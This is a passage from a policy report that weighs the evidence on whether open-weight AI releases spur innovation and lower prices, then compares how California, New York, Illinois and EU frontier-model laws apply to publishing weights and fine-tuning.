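DoorDash's six months is the time needed to remove a model that its software already depends on, so it is a poor guide to what the company would have built if nobody had published such a model. DoorDash might have paid for a cheap closed model and built nearly the same product.

Measuring what a release adds requires estimating what developers would have made without it. Very few studies have tried, and none gives a credible figure for new companies or products. There is better evidence that open weights help research and put pressure on prices.

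### What developers would have used instead

A developer who can't download a particular model can pay for a closed one through an API, use a different open model, or drop the project. The release adds a product only if the developer would otherwise have dropped the project. In the other cases, it may still make the product cheaper or better.

The closest alternative to a large company's open model is often another open model. When Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, Paweł Budzianowski, head of machine learning at the voice-assistant company PolyAI, said that it was not much more powerful than open rivals such as Falcon. *To open or not to open source* reports that he thought the release mattered more because of Meta's brand than because of the model's abilities. If he was right, many start-ups that built on Llama 2 could have built on Falcon instead.

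The estimate also depends on how soon another company would have published an equally good model. Suppose a release leads to ten extra products a month, but the other model would have come out three months later. The release then added at most 30 products, even if many people still use it years later.

Usage data show that new models differ in how much demand they create. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that some mainly attracted new users on OpenRouter, while others took users from competing models. A larger follow-up, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), found that new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mostly replaced older versions, while Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 grew without any immediate fall in the use of other models. All of these models are closed, so a release can expand the market without being open.

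Researchers also have to choose what to count as innovation, and every common measure has problems.

| Possible outcome | Why a simple count can mislead |
| --- | --- |
| New companies | Many fail quickly, and founders might have started a different company anyway |
| New products | Some have no users, and some replace similar products |
| Public code repositories | They include copies and abandoned experiments, and omit private work |
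| Research papers | Researchers may have moved from another subject |
| Patents | They take years to appear, and much software never gets one |
| Lower prices | Better hardware and competition between closed models also reduce them |

GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, 98% more than a year earlier, according to Özcan and colleagues. Some of that growth may be due to open weights, but ChatGPT and its competitors were also drawing programmers into AI. Counts of new products are also weak evidence of innovation. In *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, Cao and Bhatia (2025) found that AI coding tools led to more first-time product launches, but the number of economically viable ones rose only where the tools assisted developers rather than fully automating the work.

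### How a difference-in-differences study works

A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a release with the effects of everything else that happened around the same time. Researchers can try to remove those other effects with a difference-in-differences study, which subtracts the change in a similar group that the release did not affect. The invented figures below show how many new projects two groups of 1,000 developers published per month.

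| Group | Before the release | After the release | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model developers | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Web developers | 50 | 60 | +10 |

Estimated effect = (60 − 40) − (60 − 50) = 10 projects a month

The method assumes that without the release, the language-model developers would have gained 10 projects, as the web developers did, and reached 50. They reached 60, which is 20% more.

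Economists call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the release, so researchers check whether the two groups changed at the same rate before it. If the language-model developers had already been gaining 6 more projects than the web developers in each earlier period, most of the estimated effect would probably have appeared anyway. A second event that affected only one group would also distort the estimate.

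The estimate can also be too low. If web developers used the new model too, and published 4 of their 10 extra projects because of it, they would have gained only 6 without the release. The true effect on the language-model developers would be 14 projects, but the study would still report 10.

### Studies of the Llama releases

The theory in Habibi (2025) assumes that outsiders help improve an open model. The paper also looked for signs of that help after Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. It compared language-model researchers with GitHub contributors who did not work on AI, and found that the researchers' contributions rose relative to the other group's after the release.

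LLaMA may not have caused this increase. The two groups were already following different trends before the release, so the parallel-trends assumption is doubtful. OpenAI also released GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA, when ChatGPT had already set off a surge of interest in language models. People who studied such models had far more reason to respond to these events than people who wrote other software. Habibi had no data on who used LLaMA, so could not check whether its users accounted for the increase, and explicitly declines to draw strong causal conclusions.

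In *Foundation Models and AI Innovation*, Wu, Lin and Li (2025) studied the release of Llama 2 on Hugging Face by comparing developers of text-generation models with developers of other models. After the release, the text-generation developers moved much of their effort into other fields, presumably because a good free model had made ordinary text generators less distinctive. Experienced developers narrowed their focus, while less experienced ones tried a wider range of applications.

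This is evidence that a release changes what developers work on, but not that it makes them produce more. A developer who abandons a text model to make an image model may have made one model either way. The comparison group is also a problem, because the text-generation developers moved into the fields where the other developers already worked. If they crowded those developers out or gave them new ideas, Llama 2 affected both groups.

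### Stable Diffusion and DeepSeek

Generative AI spread first through an open image model, Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, and then through the closed ChatGPT that November. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) compares industries by the share of people's generative AI queries that concerned the kinds of tasks their workers do. As the technology spread, start-up formation was 20% higher in the more exposed industries than in the less exposed ones, and a growing share of the new companies sold AI products. The study measures the effect of generative AI in general, and the two releases were too close together for it to show how much of that effect was due to open weights.

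*Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) found an effect in the other direction. After the art site DeviantArt added an image generator in November 2022, digital artists who did not use AI published 21% fewer works relative to artists who made physical crafts. DeviantArt began including members' art in training data by default at the same time, so the artists may have been responding to that change. The generator also ran on the site, so members did not need the weights to use it. A count of new AI products would not include this kind of decline in published work.

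There seems to be no causal study of what developers built because of DeepSeek R1, the open model that shook stock markets in January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, describes what happened afterwards without claiming that R1 caused it. Weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI grew almost fortyfold, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion, but their share of the total fell from 64% to 23%.

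Open models did not grow by shrinking the use of closed ones, but closed models might have grown faster without open ones. OpenRouter was also attracting new customers throughout. Tokens are also a poor measure of innovation, since an AI agent can use millions of them on one routine task.

Investors' reactions are even less informative. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in the days after R1 attracted attention, and shares in the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI fell by 35% when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Taboga warns that other news was moving markets in both periods. Even without that news, share prices would mostly reflect which companies investors expected to make money. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields on US government bonds, which respond to expectations about the whole economy, moved differently around open releases than around closed ones. Open models also tend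 to be weaker and are more often Chinese. Those factors do not easily explain the difference in yields, but the paper acknowledges that some other feature of the models could be responsible.

### The Copilot experiment

The most convincing study of how an AI release affected open-source programmers concerns a closed product. In October 2021, GitHub launched Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The underlying model could write both Python and R, but GitHub supported only Python for business reasons. Programmers' access therefore depended on which language they used, not on how keen they were to try AI.

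*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) compares 1,187 Python packages with 1,187 matched R packages. Packages are collections of reusable code, many of them maintained by volunteers. The data run from October 2019 to December 2022, when ChatGPT began to offer R programmers help similar to what Python programmers already had. Contributions to the Python packages rose by 37% relative to the R packages, with estimates ranging from 28% to 40% depending on the method.

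The team also compared Rust, which Copilot supported, with Haskell, which it didn't, and compared the Python packages with the same packages in earlier years. These checks make it less likely that something peculiar to R explains the result. The study has a much better comparison group than Habibi's, because Python and R programmers do similar work and an outside decision determined which group's language Copilot supported.

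Much of the extra work was maintenance. Contributions that fixed or tidied existing code increased significantly more than those that added new functions, and the gap widened after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022. Yeverechyahu and colleagues suggest that existing code gives the model a well-defined problem, while a programmer adding a feature first has to decide what is worth building. Improving old code can be more valuable than adding a feature, but it isn't what supporters of open releases usually mean by new software. Much of the increase that Habibi found could also be maintenance, since a count of contributions includes both kinds.

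Programmers also did not need the weights of Copilot's model to produce more open-source code with it. If a closed assistant could raise contributions by a third, studies of Llama have to rule out closed assistants as the cause of any increase they find.

### The Linux Foundation report

Companies that support open models often cite *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, a 2025 Linux Foundation report commissioned by Meta. The report gathers existing evidence and contains no new estimate of what any release caused. The foundation's advising chief economist summarises the findings in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025), and many of them are not about open models.

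| Finding | What the evidence is about |
| --- | --- |
| About 63% of companies use open models | Open AI models |
| Two-thirds of organisations say open-source AI is cheaper to deploy | Organisations' opinions of open-source AI |
| Without open source, companies would spend 3.5 times as much on software | Ordinary open-source software |
| Countries that contribute more to open source have more start-ups | Ordinary open-source software |
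| More companies contributed to PyTorch after Meta donated it to the foundation | A change of control over a software library that was already open |
| AI can cut business units' costs by more than half | AI of any kind |

The first two rows show that open models are popular and that customers think they save money, but neither finding measures added innovation. Even the best-known adoption figure is hard to interpret. Nagle writes that 89% of organisations using AI have open-source AI somewhere in their infrastructure, while Meta's *New research*, an advertisement on Axios, refers to "some form of open source technology". By that wording, a company could count if it used a free programming library with a closed model.

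The advertisement says that open-source AI is already boosting entrepreneurship and economic growth, while the report leaves to future research whether open-source AI does "directly foster more startups, patents, or efficient R&D". Meta's money does not make the report wrong, but readers who see only the advertisement will think that researchers have already answered this question.

Özcan and colleagues also rely on figures from other sources, such as an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national GDP in the long run. They acknowledge that they infer the value of open weights from related research because studies specific to open weights are limited.

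### How far the software analogy goes

Open-source software is a reasonable guide to how open models might affect an industry. Taboga writes that proprietary software companies in the 1990s feared free alternatives would destroy their profits. Free web servers instead helped make the commercial internet possible, which created demand for paid databases and later for cloud computing. Microsoft and Oracle later earned money from open-source programs they had once competed with. Free software was most useful to organisations that needed to inspect it, change it or avoid depending on one supplier, and open models appeal to many of the same organisations.

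The analogy is weaker on cost. Once a company has a free program, another copy costs almost nothing to run, but every answer from a large model uses expensive chips. Taboga adds that turning published weights into a working service requires machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the model. Only a small part of the market can do this.

Contributions to open-weight models also work differently from contributions to open-source software. A programmer who fixes a bug in Linux can have the fix included in the next version. Someone who fine-tunes Llama creates a separate model, and Meta can't simply add the new weights to the next Llama. Outsiders can contribute tools and methods, but companies still have to pay for each large training run, which is why Taboga describes open weights as "not a volunteer commons."

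The figure of 3.5 times is especially hard to apply to open models. It is based on a scenario in which all open-source software disappears and companies have to replace it, including code that almost every program uses. If one open model disappeared, most customers could switch to another. If all of them did, customers would still have closed models, at a higher price. The loss could be large, but nobody can calculate it from the value of open-source software.

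### Research and private adaptation

The strongest evidence that open releases cause new innovation comes from research. The Georgetown review of highly cited papers showed that scientists have used weights to examine models' internal calculations and to change models in ways that closed developers did not allow. Much of that work would not have happened without an open model. This evidence is based on what researchers did, so it does not depend on a doubtful comparison group like Habibi's.

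The usefulness of open models to researchers is a stronger argument for having some good ones than for any particular release. A team studying how language models store facts can often use last year's model, or one from a different company. A new release matters more when researchers want to study an ability that older open models lack.

Businesses that adapt open models privately could plausibly create products that wouldn't have existed otherwise, but this effect is mostly unmeasured. A company that can't send its records to an outside provider could use released weights to build a product that it couldn't have built with any API. But the public cases, such as Airbnb's, don't include a comparison with a similar company that lacked the weights.

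Regulated industries show why researchers can't assume that open releases have a large effect on innovation. Banks and hospitals have strong reasons to keep data on their own machines, which favours open weights. They also want audits, guarantees and a supplier they can hold liable. Taboga observes that a downloaded file provides none of these. Some will therefore choose a closed service with a strict contract, even when an open model is good enough.

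### Effects on prices

Demirer and colleagues estimate, from prices on OpenRouter, that open models were about 90% cheaper in 2025 than closed ones of similar measured ability. Competition among hosts is one likely reason. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 in about a year, mostly through newcomers offering open models. Some open models had more than 20 sellers, while most closed models had only one.

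Open models also changed price more often, in 10.5% of weeks when weighted by use, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Closed developers usually kept a model at its launch price for as long as they sold it. In 2025, then, open models gave customers a cheaper option without visibly forcing closed developers to cut the prices of existing models. Closed developers may have responded by making new models better or cheaper at launch, which is harder to detect.

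Many customers kept paying the higher prices. Nagle and the economist Daniel Yue calculated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by moving to open models wherever these were better value, MIT Sloan reports. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, and some customers presumably paid more for reliability or support that test scores don't measure.

Closed developers cut prices in the summer of 2026. OpenAI reduced the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model in that series, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens, and the price of the mid-range Terra from $2.50 to $2. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) attributes the cuts to customers switching to cheaper Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom* names Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash as the main competitors. If these accounts are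 right, open releases have lowered prices even for people who use only closed models.

The pattern of the cuts partly supports this explanation. OpenAI left its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, at $5, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, and made its biggest cut where customers had the most cheap alternatives. But K3 was closest in ability to Sol and cost $3, so it should have put the most pressure on Sol's price, the only one OpenAI didn't cut. V4 Flash is a more likely cause of the cut to Luna. Google was also introducing cheaper closed models in the same weeks, and OpenAI may have been responding to those.

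Open competition is only one reason that AI has become cheaper. Models as good as the best of 2023 now cost about a thousandth of what those did then. The 2026 version of Demirer and colleagues' article, as quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, attributes the drop to better model designs, more efficient hardware, and competition from both closed and open models. Nobody has separated the contribution of open models from the other causes. Openness doesn't guarantee a low price. DeepSeek R1 launched at $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, but K3 launched at $15 when Sol cost $30. K3 also used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run on it than on Sol.

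Lower prices lead to innovation only if people do something new as a result. Taboga thinks cheaper tokens greatly increased total use, and notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue nearly doubled in the year to April 2026. Demirer and colleagues are more doubtful about the short run. They estimate that when one host cuts its price by 10%, use of the model through that host rises by slightly more than 10%. Some of that increase probably comes from customers who switched from another host, so total use across the market would rise by less. The two findings are compatible if developers take months to build products that lower prices make affordable, or if better models and AI agents caused most of the growth that Taboga describes.

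### A study that could settle the question

A company about to publish a model could run a much better test than any so far. It would invite several thousand developers, start-ups and research groups to apply for early access, then randomly assign applicants to three groups. The first would get the weights and money for computing. The second would get API access to the same model and the same amount of money. The third would get only the money, to spend on any model already available.

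Comparing the first two groups, which would have equally capable models, would show what the weights added. Comparing the API group with the last group would show what the new model added. Researchers would need to follow all three groups for at least two years and count products that still had paying users, papers, and companies' internal tools. They should choose these measures in advance so that nobody can pick the most favorable one later.

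The company would have to delay the public release for several months and stop participants from sharing the weights, since the comparison would end once everyone could download the model. A short delay might be enough to see which projects people start, but not which ones succeed.

Without a company willing to do this, researchers can look for rules that give some developers access and deny it to others for unrelated reasons, as GitHub's choice of languages did. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the weekly activity of open-source developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights from companies based in the European Union, which might allow a similar study of an open release. Researchers would have to check how many of those companies obeyed the licence and how many used another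 open model, such as Qwen, instead.

None of these designs would capture the effect on prices, because a price cut reaches developers in every group. To measure that effect, researchers would need to track the prices of many closed models over several years and see whether they fell more for models that gained a close open competitor than for models that didn't.

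## What the frontier-model laws in force require of an open release

California and the European Union already regulate the most capable AI models, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws bans companies from publishing a model's weights or requires them to get the model approved first. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have come much closer to a ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but the arguments over it shaped the laws that followed.

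### SB 1047 and the dispute over open weights

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text of SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Developers could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

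Reasonable care is a standard from negligence law, and it does not require a developer to prevent every harm. Under SB 1047, the evidence considered included the quality of the developer's written safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with protocols for similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The developer also had to assess what other people could do by modifying the model, such as removing its safeguards. That assessment would have been harder for a developer that published its weights.

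The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million, in addition to any damages. A developer could not use its licence to pass this liability on to people who downloaded the model.

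The most criticised rule required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection was serious for companies that publish weights, because the early wording covered all copies and derivatives on computers held by any "person". The California Legislature narrowed that wording in a June 2024 draft, and the final text covered only training and the copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down only its own copies. This made the rule workable, but a shutdown would not have affected the copies most open to misuse.

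Open-source developers also objected to the rules on derivatives. Companies that published weights did not want to be responsible for other people's fine-tuning, and fine-tuners did not want to become regulated developers. The June draft passed responsibility to fine-tuners once they used more than 25% of the original training compute. A later version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, replaced the percentage with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and the final text added that the fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the June rule would have left the original developer responsible until someone used 2.5 × 10^26 operations to fine-tune it. The final rule lowered that compute threshold to about an eighth of that amount.

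Read literally, the final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a copy cheaply fine-tuned to remove its refusals fell outside the definition. The gap was probably a drafting mistake, since the rules on testing did cover the removal of safeguards.

Supporters replied that the bill would not affect ordinary fine-tuners, because anyone who spent less than $10 million had no duties as a developer. They also pointed out that the original developer was responsible only for harm that its model caused or materially enabled. A judge would probably have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the release. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than models covered by the bill. A developer therefore couldn't have used this exclusion to defend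 a release by showing that a competitor's frontier model gave the same dangerous answers. This would have kept successive releases from gradually expanding what counted as already public.

These replies were convincing for small developers but less so for a company like Meta. No court had decided what reasonable care requires of a developer that releases weights permanently, and the safest way to avoid a court case on that question would have been to keep the best models closed.

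Newsom vetoed the bill and asked for rules based more closely on evidence of what AI systems can do. He convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower law.

### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the training-cost test. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has more duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch". During negotiations, lawmakers removed a requirement for outside audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

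SB 53 has no exemption for open models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a frontier model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights. A smaller company's report need only give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model handles, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

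Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it reviews those measures before release. The law does not set the acceptable level of risk. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* adds that neither state explicitly requires any particular test.

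A company's own framework can nevertheless limit its freedom to publish weights. If the framework rules out open release of any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons, publishing such a model would break the law, and the attorney general could seek up to $1 million. The company could avoid this by changing the framework first, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A vague framework is safer still because it is harder to break. Companies therefore have a reason to promise little, although customers and journalists can read the published framework and see how little they have promised.

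Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes publicly available information from its definition of catastrophic risk, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model (roughly, any general-purpose AI model). An American company therefore can't leave information about a dangerous procedure out of its risk assessment just because a Chinese open model already explains it. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not settle how a company should assess hacking that the model carries out itself.

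### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. The amendment removed the prohibition and adopted most of California's definitions and duties.

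New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

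The act covers frontier models that anyone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. A closed developer could in theory avoid the law by refusing customers there, but a company that has published its weights can't stop people in New York from running them. The law could therefore apply to a foreign developer that has never done business in the state, though collecting a penalty from it would be much harder.

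Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the date of signature as 6 July, while *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives 7 July. From January 2027, companies must file their disclosure statements and protect whistleblowers, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The act sets no later date for basic transparency reports and incident reports, so these should also be required from 2027.

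Illinois differs from the other two states mainly in requiring a yearly audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor must check whether a large developer has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The company must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor does not have to test the model, so a company could pass the audit and still publish a dangerous model if its framework allowed that. The audit falls well short of the mandatory safety tests that Amodei has proposed.

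In Illinois, making a model available mainly for research, development or evaluation does not count as deployment, while New York's exception covers only development and evaluation. A company could therefore argue that a research-only release of weights needs no transparency report in Illinois. That argument is plausible if the weights go only to selected laboratories, but much weaker if anyone can download them.

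All three states regulate by training compute, which can miss capable open models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so training it on 40 trillion tokens, a large amount, would take about 10^25 operations. Reaching the states' threshold of 10^26 would take about 400 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, perhaps substantially, but on this rough estimate one of the largest American open models could fall below the threshold. Distilled models are even more likely to fall below it, because the definitions do not mention the compute used to train the larger model whose answers they learn from.

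California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether lawmakers should update the definitions, including the threshold. Congress could also override some or all of these state rules.

### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider, normally the company that developed it, must:

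- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is based elsewhere

More duties apply when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The provider must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft, and track and report serious incidents.

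Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. A company that publishes weights but keeps its data secret must therefore disclose something about the data, as a closed developer must. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The exemption also depends on the licence. People must be free to use, change and share the model, and the provider can't make money from access to it. Charging for commercial use counts as making money, even if other users pay nothing, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Muse Spark Open would probably fail this test, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Meta and some uses are forbidden. Muse Glimmer has an Apache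 2.0 licence and could pass. Its training would take about 7 × 10^24 operations even if all 30 billion parameters processed 40 trillion tokens, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The exemption therefore mainly helps smaller models with free licences and does little for open models near the frontier.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and access to a model, require a company to reduce risks and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

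The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records that the amending regulation appeared on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. The regulation postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into certain regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) adds that the AI Office is now solely responsible for supervising an AI system when the same company made both the system and its underlying model.

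The AI Office has said it prefers to start with talks about compliance, and it may use its formal powers if the talks fail. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission, although Meta declined in 2025. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies.

The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026.

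| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) | August 2025 (enforceable since August 2026) |
| Training compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Every provider of a systemic-risk model |
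| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No, but the AI Office can evaluate the model |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Exemption for open models | None | None | None | From some basic duties, below systemic risk |
| When a fine-tuner is covered | Its own training compute exceeds 10^26 | Its own training compute exceeds 10^26 | Probably the same | It uses more than a third of the original compute |

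All four regimes shorten their deadlines or add steps in some cases. In the three states, for example, a developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### A large company that publishes its weights

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $100 billion trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and plans to publish the weights under its own licence. The model is above every threshold in the table. The company is a large frontier developer under the three states' laws, and in the EU it loses the open-source exemption because of the model's systemic risk.

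Much of the work before release costs about the same as it would for a closed model. The company has to write its safety framework, send the states summaries of risks from its internal use of models, file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois, and adopt a copyright policy for the EU. From 2028 it also has to pay an auditor. On the day of release it needs a transparency report, which can be part of the technical document that companies normally publish with a model. It has to publish the required risk summaries no later than the weights, but the states do not require the full evaluation results.

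Testing is likely to cost more for an open model. The state laws don't explicitly require a company to test versions that attackers have modified, as SB 1047 would have. But the EU requires companies to identify and reduce systemic risks, which is harder to do without such tests because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards. OpenAI did this extra work when it ran worst-case tests on gpt-oss. The risks of an open model are also harder to reduce, since its developer can't rely on filters or account suspensions after release.

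The state laws require companies to explain how they protect "unreleased" weights from theft, so this duty ends once a company publishes the weights. It still has to protect the model until release, because a theft during testing could put a dangerous version into circulation before anyone had assessed it.

An open release changes the duty to report incidents more than any other duty. The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, and their definitions suit models that remain under the developer's control.

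| Incident that a developer must report | How it applies to published weights |
| --- | --- |
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury | Rarely applies, because the licence usually allows anyone to copy and change them |
| A catastrophic risk causes actual harm | Applies, but the developer may never learn which model the attacker used |
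| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Unclear, because the developer gave up control of downloaded copies |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Applies mainly to copies that the developer still runs |

If an intruder steals the weights of a closed model and uses them in an attack that kills ten people, the developer has to report it. If the attacker had legally downloaded the same weights from an open developer, that developer would probably not have to report the attack, because the threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The developer might still have to report it if it counted as a loss of control, or if the attacker had changed the weights in a way the licence forbade.

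The deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois run from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. An open developer that never hears about an attack has not missed a deadline, and none of the three laws requires it to monitor other people's copies. The duty is easy to comply with but produces little information, and it may discourage developers from looking for misuse. Members of the public can also report incidents, which could help if an inference host or a victim identifies the model.

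The EU requires more of providers of systemic-risk models, who must track and document serious incidents as well as report those they learn about. An open developer can't observe private use, but it can provide a way to report problems, follow security research and ask large hosts for information. The Commission will have to decide how much of this monitoring is enough. Its power to have a model recalled does not extend to private copies.

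For a first violation, this company could be fined at most $1 million in an American state, or 0.001% of its annual revenue, compared with about $3 billion in the EU. Even if the Commission rarely imposes large fines, the EU rules are much more likely than the state laws to affect the company's decision to publish.

The state laws add little to the extra cost of opening a model in the release rule described earlier, because most of their duties apply equally to closed models. EU law adds more, through its requirements for testing, risk reduction and incident tracking. A research laboratory with little revenue would have only the basic duties in the three states, even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. In California and New York, the penalties for reporting and framework violations apply only to large developers. The version of Illinois's SB 315 that the Senate passed also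 limits these penalties to large developers, and Latham & Watkins gives the same maximum amounts for the signed law. The EU has no revenue threshold, so the same laboratory would have the full set of systemic-risk duties if its model exceeded 10^25 operations.

### A start-up that fine-tunes the model

Suppose a start-up downloads those weights and fine-tunes them on a billion tokens of hospital records. If the model uses 42 billion parameters per token, as Muse Spark Open does, the fine-tuning takes about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/500,000 of the compute used in the original training.

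In California and New York, the result may still be a frontier model, because the definition adds the compute for later changes to the compute for the original training. But a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to cross the threshold. This most naturally means that only the start-up's own computing counts, so the start-up is not a frontier developer. Illinois omits those words and defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power" that meets the threshold. A lawyer could argue that this includes the original company's computing. Legislators probably didn't intend that, and the main penalties wouldn't apply to a start-up with modest revenue, but a clearer definition would remove the doubt.

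In the EU, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 4 × 10^25 operations. Even then, the fine-tuner's duties cover only the modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the start-up does not know how much compute the original company used, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for others, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*.

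| Rule | Compute the start-up would need to use | Multiple of its actual use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York | More than 10^26 | About 400,000 |
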